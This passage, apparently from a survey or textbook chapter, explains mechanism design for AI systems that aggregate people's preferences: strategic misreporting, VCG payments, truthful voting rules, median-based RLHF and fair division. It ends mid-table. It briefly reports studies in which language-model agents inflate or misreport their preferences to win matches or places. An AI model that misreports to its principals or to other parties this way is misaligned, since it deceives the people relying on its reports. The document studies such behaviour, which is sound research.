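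Smaller values of β also discourage misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with the most votes winning and ties broken at random. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options respectively. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to that voter on average, while a vote for the second option makes it win and is worth 0.4. If β is 1, the voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, so honesty is worth 0.83 and lying 0.80. Among all possible sets of values that add up to 1, the share where the best vote depends on other people's votes falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

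The remedy is weakest for AIs whose decisions matter most. In the grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100, so the demonstration had to matter far more to that person than the AI's later behaviour. A few hours of work might meet this condition if the AI will only choose a lunch menu, but not if it will run a health service.

### Gaming a tax planner

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an AI planner and simulated workers adapted to each other. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The planner set income tax rates for each of ten simulated years and shared the revenue equally. In one version, it maximized an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to low earners, much as a concave sum favours the worse-off. The planner could observe incomes but not skills.

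High-income workers learned to shift their earnings between years to pay less tax. This works when a higher tax bracket has a lower rate. For example, suppose the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins earned in a year, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything more. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, while someone who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80. The planner likewise set its highest rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and much lower rates just above that. Zheng and colleagues found no such gaming under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

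The planner still raised the weighted average of utilities above what a leading formula from tax theory achieved, by more than 8% with four workers and by 2% with ten. Welfare maximization can therefore still be useful despite gaming, particularly if the planner learns how people will respond. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the work, also tested a learned tax on human participants. The tax matched the formula's balance between equality and productivity and achieved higher weighted welfare.

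But the workers could use only the tricks the simulation allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the planner's advantage depends on the choice of welfare function and on workers having no other ways to respond. Real taxpayers can also hide income, hire accountants or move abroad.

### How much must a liar know?

A common reply is that lying is risky for a stakeholder who doesn't know what others will report, and this is true when the AI chooses among a few separate options. In the example with X, Y and Z, B's lie works because C rates Z at 0.8. If C had instead rated X at 0.9, Y at 1 and Z at 0, B's rating Y at 0 would have made X win, and B would have got nothing instead of 0.7. Since the lie gains B 0.3 in the first case and loses 0.7 in the second, B should lie only if the first case is more than 70% likely.

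A stakeholder who knows the AI's rule can gain by lying without knowing anything about the others if the same lie helps whatever they report. Suppose the AI divides computing time between A and B to maximize the plain sum of their reported utilities, where A reports a multiple of √x for a share x and B reports a multiple of √y for a share y. B always gets more time by claiming a larger multiple, whatever A claims. Understating utility works in the same way under maximin, as does reporting linear utility in Nash bargaining over one good.

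Stakeholders can also gain by misreporting when they know only part of what others will report. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with varying amounts of information about the other voters. When information was limited, the Borda count was relatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was relatively hard. This is a concern for standard language-model training, which approximates the Borda count. Users of a deployed AI can also learn by trial and error which misreports help them, since they see what it does after each round of feedback.

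People may increasingly leave such calculations to AI agents that negotiate for them. Experiments suggest that these agents don't always lie, even when they are able to. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models in a game where an adviser privately knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. Theory predicts that the adviser will be deliberately vague. Without prompting, the models instead added their bias to the true number so consistently that a listener could subtract it. When the researchers told them how many categories the vague advice should have, the stronger reasoning models worked out the categories exactly. But vagueness usually made the adviser worse off in this setup, so the result doesn't show how the models behave when lying would benefit them.

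In other experiments, agents could gain by misreporting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about everyone's preferences. One procedure, the Boston mechanism, fills each place with people who listed it first before considering anyone's second choice, so someone whose favourite is oversubscribed can gain by listing a safer option first. Agents that misreported under this mechanism got better matches, and other agents got worse ones as a result. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, misreporting often left the agents who did it worse off, even when a better lie existed.

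In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited number of places, which went to those with the highest reports. The agents inflated their reports, which the researchers compared with a neutral second report to rule out ordinary variation. Rewarding the agents for accuracy reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it, because a high report could still win a place.

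## Can payments make honest reporting the best choice?

People can gain by lying when a false report can change the AI's decision without any penalty to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, makes each person pay for the effect they have on everyone else. It is a truthful mechanism, meaning that honest reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others report.

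Under VCG, the AI asks each person how much money each option is worth to them and chooses the option with the largest total. It then charges each person the loss that their presence causes the others. This loss is the largest total value the others could have had without that person, minus the total value the others get from the chosen option.

Suppose A values option X at $10, B values option Y at $6 and C values Y at $3. Each values the other option at $0. The AI chooses X because its total value is $10, compared with $9 for Y. Without A, the AI would have chosen Y, which is worth $9 to B and C, so A pays $9 and gains $1 overall. B and C pay nothing, because the AI would still have chosen X if either of them had been absent.

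B could make Y win by claiming that it's worth more than $7. Without B, the AI would choose X, which is worth $10 to A and C together. Y is worth only $3 to them, all of it to C, so B would have to pay the $7 difference for an outcome it values at $6. A can't reduce its payment by claiming less, because it pays the same amount for any claim above $9 and loses if it claims less than that.

An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid is a special case. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* compares it with two simpler rules. If the winner pays nothing, everyone exaggerates, and if the winner pays their own bid, everyone has reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

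### Why honesty is always best

Take one person, and let v(a) be what option a is truly worth to them. Let R(a) be the total that everyone else reports for a, and let H be the largest value of R for any option. If the AI chooses a, the person pays H − R(a), which leaves them with

v(a) − (H − R(a)) = v(a) + R(a) − H

This person's report can't change H, so they want the option with the largest v(a) + R(a). The AI picks the option with the largest sum of their report and R(a). If they report honestly, the AI picks the option they want, so a lie can't get them a better one. This holds even if others lie, so nobody has to guess what anyone else will say.

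If no option has a negative value for anyone, people who report honestly never end up below zero, because the winning total is always at least H. Zero here means getting a worthless option for free, so someone with a good alternative elsewhere could still prefer to leave.

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that only mechanisms of this type both make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to efficient decisions. A designer can replace H with any amount that the person's own report doesn't affect.

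### Why the payments fit a plain sum

The proof works because a person's own value and the payment add up to the total that the AI maximizes. Suppose the AI instead maximized the sum of square roots and charged each person for the loss in the others' square roots. Each person would want their full value to count, but the AI would count only its square root. As with ratings from 0 to 1, they could cancel the square root by reporting the square of their true value. The reports would then be 100, 36 and 9, and the AI would choose X, just as it would if it maximized the plain sum of honest reports. If people reported honestly, it would choose Y, whose sum of square roots is 4.18, compared with 3.16 for X.

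Another kind of payment can make honest reporting the best choice under the concave sum in this example. The AI charges each person on the winning side the smallest claim they could have made with their side still winning. Y wins, so B pays about $2.05 and C pays about $0.51. Neither can lower their own price by changing their claim. A could make X win only by claiming more than $17.49, and would then pay $17.49 for something worth $10.

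According to Nisan, such threshold payments make honesty the best choice whenever each person has a single private number, their value for winning, and raising that number never turns a win into a loss. He gives maximin as one rule that these payments can support.

The example meets this condition only because the AI already knows that each person gets 0 from the option they don't want. Suppose it doesn't know this about A. If A gets 18 from X and 0 from Y, X should win, because √18 is 4.24 and the square roots for B and C add up to 4.18. If A gets 120 from X and 100 from Y, Y should win, because X adds only 0.95 to A's square root. Let p be how much more A pays when X wins than when Y wins. In the first case, A will report honestly only if p is at most 18. But in the second case, A gains 20 from X, which is more than p, so A would do better by pretending to be in the first case, and no payments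 can prevent this.

Even with two options, payments can make honest reporting the best choice when the AI maximizes a sum of concave functions of how much each person gains from the decision. They can't when the functions are of how well off each person is, because a well-off person can always pose as a badly off person with slightly less at stake.

With three or more options, concave functions of people's gains fail too. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if people's values can be any numbers at all, and each option wins for some set of reports, then every truthful rule chooses the option with the largest

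c(a) + w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

The weights w₁ to wₙ and the bonus c(a) for each option are fixed in advance. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan give shorter proofs of the theorem in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. Marchant and Mishra confirm in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that the theorem doesn't hold when there are only two options. The theorem also doesn't settle what is possible when values have more structure, such as when people care only about their own share of several goods.

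### Money that has to leave the group

The $9 that A pays has to go somewhere. If the AI split it between B and C, each would get $4.50. B could then raise its share to $4.95 by claiming $6.90 instead of $6, because X would still win and A's payment would rise to $9.90. If the AI gave the money back to A, A could exaggerate without losing any money.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, in general, a truthful mechanism that always picks the option with the largest total can't also guarantee that the payments add up to zero (summarized in Nath and Sandholm, 2016, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*). Somebody outside the group must take the surplus, which economists call "money burning".

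The AI can return some of the money if each person's rebate depends only on the other people's reports. One method gives each of n people 1/n of what the mechanism would have collected without them. Without B, A would have paid $3, so B gets $1. Without C, A would have paid $6, so C gets $2. Without A, there would have been no conflict and no payment, so A gets nothing. This returns $3 of the $9.

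The AI can return all the payments if it ignores somebody's values. For example, it could ignore C's values and give C whatever the others pay. X then beats Y by $10 to $6, and A pays C $6. X is the right choice here, but if A valued X at only $8, the AI would still choose X, although Y is worth $9 to B and C together. Nath and Sandholm prove that any deterministic truthful mechanism that treats the options alike and always balances its payments must ignore at least one person. This matters less in a large group, because the smallest achievable worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. In their experiments with real data, a simple randomized version lost 5 to 100 times less than the worst case.

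*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) proposes an auction in which bidders don't know which payment rule will apply. Suppose the bids are 9, 6 and 1, so the winner would normally pay 6. The auctioneer announces two rules beforehand and selects one after the bids, by a procedure that nobody can influence. Under the first, the winner pays 6 and the other two receive 3 each. Under the second, nobody pays or receives anything. Payments sum to zero under both rules. If each bidder considers only the rule that is worse for them, the winner expects to pay 6 and the others expect to receive nothing, as in the ordinary auction, so their incentives don't change.

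This depends heavily on how people think about uncertainty. The second bidder could bid 8 instead of 6, still lose, and receive 4 instead of 3 under the first rule. The lie leaves the bidder no worse off under the second rule, so anyone who gives the first rule any weight has a reason to lie. Odahara also shows that if everyone knows the exact probability of each rule, and none is zero, the method works only for payments that already balance.

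### Trades that need a subsidy

A developer who knows how likely different values are can settle for a weaker guarantee, that telling the truth is best on average for each person if everyone else does so. An AI can then choose the outcome with the largest total and still balance the payments. But this may not be possible if people are free to refuse to take part.

Suppose an AI arranges a sale of computing time between a seller who values it at $4 and a buyer who values it at $7. Under VCG, the buyer pays $4 and the seller receives $7, so someone else has to supply the other $3. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that a subsidy is still needed under the weaker standard of honesty. If the two values are private and independent, and either person might have the higher one, no mechanism without outside money can keep both people honest and willing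 to take part while completing every worthwhile trade. A fixed price of $5 would need no subsidy and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would prevent a sale from someone who values the time at $6 to someone who values it at $9.

Shared costs lead to a similar shortfall. Suppose two hospitals could share a $10,000 AI model that is worth $6,000 to each of them. Buying it is worthwhile because its combined value is $12,000, but neither hospital could justify the cost alone. VCG charges each hospital the cost minus the other's value, or $4,000, which leaves $2,000 of the cost unpaid.

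### Collusion and wealth

VCG protects against individual liars but not against groups. If B and C each claim that Y is worth $11, Y wins by $22 to $10. C's claim alone would still beat A's, so B's claim doesn't change the outcome and B pays nothing. The same is true of C, and A loses the better option. B could do this alone by opening a second account, which is a serious risk for an AI that takes reports from the public online.

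Measuring value in money also favours the rich. Suppose A has $100,000, B and C have $10,000 each, and an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the wealth. B and C would together pay $9 for Y, and each of their dollars counts for ten of A's, so Y does nine times as much good as X when measured in utility. VCG still chooses X. It therefore gives people who are badly off less weight than a plain sum of utilities would, and a concave sum would give them more weight still.

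Roberts's formula allows a partial remedy. If the AI gave B and C ten times A's weight, Y would win by 90 to 10. B and C would pay nothing, and A would have to pay $90 to get X. The AI would have to fix the weights in advance, using information about who is poor that people can't manipulate. The weights could then favour poorer people in general, but unlike a concave function, they couldn't adjust to how badly off each person would be under each option.

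Large payments cause another problem, because each dollar matters more to people when they have less money left. Suppose someone has $100 and would give up half of their remaining money to get option *a* instead of option *b*. They would pay $50 extra for *a* if *b* were free, but only $25 extra if *b* already cost $50. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) proves that if there are at least three options and even one such person might be present among people with ordinary VCG preferences, any mechanism that keeps VCG's main properties must make one person a dictator who chooses from a fixed price list. When payments are small compared with people's wealth, VCG should still be close to truthful.

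### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen et al., NeurIPS, 2025) applies VCG to language models. In the paper's setting, a company fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company trains the model to maximize the sum of the groups' average rewards, weighted by group size, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

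Without payments, honest reporting is usually not a group's best choice. If a group likes some answers more than others but gives every answer at least a little value, it can always gain by understating its value for the answer it likes least, even without knowing what the other groups report. If its lowest value is already zero, it can't understate it, but Sun and colleagues argue that some other lie will very probably work.

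For example, suppose the original model gives two answers equally often. Group 1 values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0.5. Group 2 values the first at 0 and the second at 1. The groups are the same size, and the company uses the standard penalty at strength 1.

| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 reports 0 for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives the first answer | 38% | 50% |
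| Value to group 1 | 0.69 | **0.75** |
| Value to group 2 | **0.62** | 0.50 |
| Group 1's payment under VCG | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Group 1's value minus payment | **0.66** | 0.63 |

The company sets group 1's payment by comparing the trained model with the one it would have trained for group 2 alone. For each model, it adds group 2's reward and the penalty, then charges group 1 the difference between the two totals. In effect, it treats the penalty as part of the other groups' interests. The same proof then shows that each group does best by reporting both its reward model and its size honestly, and that no honest group ends up with a negative net benefit.

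Sun and colleagues note that the method doesn't work for Nash welfare or maximin, because neither objective can be split into one term per group. A sum of square roots can be split that way, but groups could still gain by squaring their reports.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. To save computing time, the researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the models in different proportions, and chose the best blend. They then tested what happened when a group lied about its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but raised its payment by more than the improvement was worth to it. Honest reporting gave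 the highest net benefit in every case they report.

The groups in these experiments were reward models, so the results don't show whether real organizations would understand the payments or trust them. Calculating exact payments for n groups also takes substantial compute, because it requires n extra training runs, each leaving out one group. The company could instead compare the final model with checkpoints saved during training, which takes almost no extra compute but no longer guarantees that honest reporting is each group's best choice. Stopping the extra runs early keeps that guarantee, but the company might then have to pay some groups. Errors in measuring rewards are a smaller problem, because if every score is within ε of the truth, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

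Companies may have little reason to pay these costs yet. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, misreporting isn't a major issue for today's chatbots, but the problem will probably grow as AIs make more consequential decisions.

### Paying raters for effort

Most people who compare answers for a language model are workers, not customers. They may not care what the model does, so they have little reason to steer it, but they can save time by choosing without reading the answers. The developer therefore has to pay them in a way that rewards both effort and honesty, often with no correct choice to check theirs against.

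One approach is to compare raters with each other. If each rater earned a dollar for every match with another rater, they could all always choose the first answer and match perfectly. The developer can prevent this by taking how often two raters match on the same question and subtracting how often one rater's choice on one question matches the other's choice on a different question. Two raters who always choose the first answer then score 100% minus 100%, or zero. Two careful raters might match 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones, for a score of 30%.

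Many such schemes make honesty best only for someone who wants the highest average score. A rater who needs to pass a threshold to earn a bonus might prefer a riskier strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for questions with two possible answers in which no other strategy gives a better chance than honesty of reaching any given score. The scheme would therefore work for any rater who prefers higher scores to lower ones.

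*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a poster by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan at a 2025 ICML conference workshop, directly addresses comparisons between answers. It models raters who choose how hard to work and whether to be honest, and it sets out three properties that a payment scheme should have, covering uninformed answers, honesty and effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three properties.

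Paying for agreement is risky when raters disagree because of their values. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. A rater in the minority matches a randomly chosen colleague 20% of the time by answering honestly and 80% of the time by giving the majority's answer. Subtracting matches on other questions doesn't remove this incentive if the rater can predict what the majority will say. The developer could then lose the minority's preferences before applying any welfare function.

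Some raters are also stakeholders, such as nurses who rate an assistant that their own hospital will use. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging raters so that honesty is their best choice, perhaps through taxes set by a public agency or adjustments to their pay. The nurses would then need to be paid for careful reading and charged for their influence on the model. A large enough charge could discourage them from rating at all.

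## Can honest reporting be secured without payments?

Many AIs can't charge people for influence. A public service may not want to sell it, and an AI that schedules computers for teams within one company has no money to collect from them. Without payments, few rules make honest reporting everyone's best strategy.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance, when people may rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

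- **It is dictatorial.** One person, fixed in advance, always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Someone who merely happens to cast the deciding vote isn't a dictator in this sense.
- **At most two options can ever win.** Every other option loses even if everybody ranks it first.
- **Somebody can sometimes gain by lying.**

A majority vote between two options gives people no reason to misreport their preference, because voting against the option they prefer can only hurt its chances. But someone has to choose those two options without knowing what people want.

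Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help secure honest reports. Suppose a person could submit either of two sets of utilities that rank the options identically, and the AI would pick a different winner for each. The person would prefer the same one of those winners whichever set was true, so if their true utilities produced the other winner, they would gain by lying. A truthful rule without payments or chance must therefore ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, but every welfare sum needs that information, whatever its curvature.

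### Leaving the choice to chance

Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. As Kleine Buening and colleagues summarize it, a truthful voting rule must then be a lottery over dictatorial rules and "duples", which only ever choose between two fixed options. When there are at least three options, requiring the rule to pick any option that everyone ranks first excludes the duples and leaves only random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and picks that person's favourite. This rule is truthful because a person's report matters only if the AI draws them, in which case they get the option they named.

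Random dictatorship can be very wasteful, for example when A and B each have a favourite that is worthless to the other, and there is a compromise that both like almost as much as their own favourite.

| Option | Utility for A | Utility for B | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.8** |
| B's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule never picks the compromise, because nobody ranks it first. Each person expects 0.5, so both would rather have the compromise for certain. With ten people in the same position, each would expect only 0.1.

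Kleine Buening and colleagues use this kind of case to set a limit on every truthful method of learning from human feedback. Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater, and they all share a second choice, worth just under 1 to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice then has a total value of nearly k, while each favourite has a total value of about 1. A duple can pick the second choice only if it is one of the duple's two fixed answers. If enough answers could have been the shared second choice, at least one of them has almost no chance of being picked this way.

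With k raters, a truthful method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, even with unlimited data. With ten raters, it could lose about 90% of that total. Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and chooses their favourite option, reaches this limit when utilities are never negative. Each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as the option with the largest total, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the largest.

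### Choosing the median

Gibbard's theorems assume that people may have any preferences. More rules give people no reason to misreport when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

Suppose three people are deciding how cautious an AI should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their favourite settings are 2, 4 and 9. If the AI used the average, it would choose 5, and the person who wants 4 could get it by reporting 1. If it used the median, it would choose 4, and nobody could gain by lying.

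To prove this, let m be the median when a person reports honestly. If m is that person's favourite, they can't do better. If their favourite is above m, any other report at or above m leaves the median unchanged, and a report below m either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from their favourite. The same argument works in reverse if their favourite is below m. The proof holds whatever the others report.

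If everyone loses one unit of utility for each step away from their favourite, the median also maximizes the plain sum, but it can still leave a minority badly off. Suppose two people want 0, one wants 10, and each person's utility is 10 minus the distance from their favourite. The median is 0, which leaves the third person with zero utility. The sum of the square roots of their utilities is largest at 2, and the maximin outcome is 5.

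Moulin showed in 1980 that a developer can add fixed ballots to a median vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two extra ballots at 5 would move the median in this case from 0 to 5. But the developer must place them before learning what people want. If the third person's favourite were 4, the same extra ballots would make the median 4, even though the sum of square roots would be largest at 0.

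### The median of what raters want

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to human feedback in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most likely. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a separate linear reward, with one weight for each feature of an answer, to each rater's comparisons.
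2. Draw a region around each rater's estimated weights that very probably contains the true ones. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible combination, which gives all the medians that fit the data.
4. Score each policy, or way of answering, by how well it does under the least favourable of these medians.
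5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median prevents the rater who claimed to love exclamation marks from changing the result. The other 100 raters give exclamation marks a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever that rater claims, and the accurate answer wins.

The guarantees rely on the strong assumption that the model can vary each feature over its full range without affecting the others. The best policy then uses as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median weight matters, so a majority vote decides whether to use more or less of each feature. Raters in the majority already get what they want, and raters in the minority can't change the result by claiming a stronger preference. The assumption is doubtful for written answers, because an answer can't be both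 as brief and as detailed as possible.

If the algorithm knew the raters' reported weights exactly, honesty would always be best. With limited data, estimation errors can change the result of a close vote, so a rater may gain slightly by lying. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Each rater's comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour the model might adopt, not just the best kind, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

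If everyone is honest, the loss in average utility is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

when the comparisons cover the best policy well. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the developer needs eight times as much data altogether.

The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more raters join. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but can fail if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give humour a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The average is −0.34, so maximizing the plain sum would mean as little humour as possible. The median stays at 0.1 however many raters there are, so the model would instead be as humorous as possible, against the wishes of the 40% who have the most at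 stake.

### Choosing from a menu

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a general test for truthfulness. It considers an AI that makes many choices between pairs of options, for people whose utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. The AI's "impact" is the average effect of its choices on each feature, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

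In this setting, a rule is truthful exactly when each person always gets their favourite impact from a menu that their own report can't change. If such a menu exists, lying can only get a person another impact on the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, if a rule is truthful, we can take a person's menu to be every impact they could bring about by varying their report, and reporting honestly gets them their favourite.

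Other truthful rules also let each person choose from a menu set by the other people's reports. In the example with favourite settings of 2, 4 and 9, the person who wants 4 can choose any setting from 2 to 9, because the other two reports set those limits. Under VCG, each option on the menu has a price.

The test doesn't provide a list of truthful rules, and finding a complete list is a long-standing open problem. One large family of truthful rules is "voting by issues", in which the AI makes each choice by looking only at which option each person prefers. Extra support for an option must never make the AI less likely to choose it, and the AI must follow a unanimous preference. Majority voting on each choice and drawing a new random dictator for each choice both qualify.

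A single model can usually imitate random dictatorship by choosing each option about as often as people prefer it. Standard language-model training produces such a model if raters are perfectly consistent, the comparisons match the choices the AI will face, and the trained model gives each answer with the probability that its reward implies.

This seems to contradict the earlier example in which two of five raters made Y win by falsely ranking X last. That lie worked because the developer trained the model to give only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the model instead chooses between random pairs of the three answers, using the fitted probabilities:

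| Answer | How often the model gives it if all are honest | How often if the two raters lie |
|---|---|---|
| X | 53% | 40% |
| Y | 47% | 47% |
| Z | 0% | 13% |

The lie only replaces some of X with Z, which the two liars like less, without making Y more common. But developers usually want a model to favour the best answers more strongly than this, which brings back the incentive to lie. Raters who choose inconsistently can also gain by exaggerating.

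Like the median, random dictatorship does not account for how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people prefer option P by 0.1 and one person prefers option Q by 2. The plain sum is higher for Q by 1.1, but random dictatorship picks P 90% of the time, so it produces less total welfare than a coin toss would. If we measure welfare relative to choosing at random, so that people can have negative welfare, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable gain, or even make total welfare negative.

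The losses were limited in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how much they cared than in which option they thought was better. When people's choices were highly consistent, random dictatorship also gave the smallest differences in welfare between people. But it left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than random choices would have.

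A developer could prevent such harm by maximizing the plain sum while keeping everyone's welfare above a floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. But if the weights come from people's own reports, people have a new reason to claim to be badly harmed.

### Withholding part of each share

An AI that divides resources has another way to discourage lies, which is to withhold part of what each person would have received. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use this to approximate the division with the largest sum of logarithms. No truthful rule can always produce that division exactly without payments. With equal weights for everyone, their Partial Allocation mechanism works as follows:

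1. Find the division that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of everyone's reported utilities.
2. For each person, find the division that would do this for the others if that person were absent.
3. Let the person keep only a fraction f of everything in their share from step 1, where

f = (product of the others' utilities in step 1) / (product of the others' utilities in step 2)

Nobody in the group receives what the AI withholds.

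Suppose A and B share computing time and storage. A values all the computing time at 3 and all the storage at 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. Value is proportional to the amount received. If both report honestly, step 1 gives A all the computing time and B all the storage, which is worth 3 to B. Without A, B would get both resources, worth 4, so A keeps 3/4 of the computing time. By the same calculation, B keeps 3/4 of the storage.

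Now suppose A claims that storage is worth twice as much as time.

| | A honest | A lies |
|---|---|---|
| A's share in step 1 | all the time | all the time and ¼ of the storage |
| True value of that share to A | 3.00 | **3.25** |
| Value of B's share in step 1 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Fraction A keeps | 75% | 56% |
| What A finally gets | **2.25** | 1.83 |

A would benefit from the lie if it kept the whole share, but the lie takes so much from B that A has to give up more than it gains.

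Honesty is always A's best strategy. A's final utility is f times the value of A's share, and this equals the product of everyone's utilities in step 1 divided by a number that A's report can't affect. If A is honest, the AI chooses the division that makes this product as large as possible. Cole and colleagues point out that this is VCG applied to the logarithms of people's utilities, with the withheld fraction in place of a payment. Withholding a fraction works for the sum of logarithms the way money payments work for the plain sum. The AI also doesn't need to compare utilities between people, because doubling all of one person's utilities leaves every f unchanged.

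With n people of equal weight, everyone keeps at least ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1) of the value they would have had in step 1. This fraction is ½ for two people and about 0.44 for three, and it never falls below 1/e (about 0.37). No truthful rule can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n), which is ¾ for two people and approaches ½ in large groups. If people value each resource in proportion to its amount, as A and B do, nobody would prefer another person's reduced share to their own.

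The waste is greatest when there is only one resource. If two people share 100 units and each person's utility is proportional to their share, the mechanism assigns each of them 50 but lets them keep only 25. An equal split would also give them no reason to lie, and it would waste nothing, because there is nothing to learn about what they want. The mechanism is therefore more useful when people want different things.

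The AI must also know how utility changes as it withholds more of a share. If utility is the square root of the amount, halving someone's utility means withholding three quarters of their share. The method still works if the AI knows this relationship in advance, but it doesn't stop people from lying about how quickly their returns diminish, as they can in Nash bargaining.

Less goes to waste when many people want each item. Cole and colleagues propose another mechanism for this case. It gives everyone the same budget of tokens, and prices rise until each person can spend their whole budget on part of a single item that offers them the best value. If people would spend at least ten budgets on every item in the ideal division, everyone gets at least 10/11 of the value they would get in that division. The motivating example is Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when citizens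 used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

Neither mechanism helps when an AI must choose one policy for everybody, because it can't withhold part of a shared policy from one person. People who would contribute their own resources may also refuse to join, because they could get back less than they put in.

### Not asking what people want

An AI could also avoid asking people about their preferences. The AI that Heitzig and Potham propose maximizes a concave sum of people's power and forms no beliefs about what those people actually want. Nobody can gain by exaggerating how much they want something, understating how happy they are, or rating answers dishonestly, because the objective uses none of this information. People still express their wishes by choosing among the options the AI offers, and if those options are fixed, they have no reason to choose dishonestly.

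People may have reason to influence which options they get. Suppose A can attain two goals and B can attain four, and the AI can add one more for either of them. At ξ = 1, each person's term in the sum is −1 divided by the number of goals they can attain. Helping A raises the total by 0.17 and helping B raises it by 0.05, so the AI helps A. If B hides being able to attain three of the four goals, helping B appears to raise the total by 0.50, and the AI helps B instead. People could hide savings, skills or friends who would help them. This would be harder if they had to live without what they hid, as with demonstrations that are hard to fake.

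Heitzig and Potham model how people adapt to the AI's past behaviour, but they don't assume that people work out its policy and respond in the way that benefits themselves most. They leave how people might affect one another's power to future research.

An AI that ignores people's goals can also give them worse options. If it can offer a patient either the one treatment they want or three they would never choose, this measure of power scores the three higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts without knowing people's goals and gradually learns them. The patient would then be more likely to get the treatment they wanted, but people would again have a reason to mislead the AI about their goals.

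## Will several AIs that each maximize a welfare sum cooperate?

AIs that all maximize the same welfare sum have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two AIs each choose plan B or plan S. If they choose the same plan, two people get a utility of 1 each, and if they choose different plans, both people get 0. Matching on B produces the same welfare as matching on S under any welfare function, so maximizing welfare gives neither AI a reason to prefer one plan. If each AI picks at random, they will mismatch half the time. A convention or a short message would solve this.

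AIs may also count different people in their welfare sums. Suppose two towns of equal size each have an AI that can share the town's spare ambulances with the other town or keep them. The table gives the utility of each resident of town 1, then of town 2.

| | Town 2 shares | Town 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
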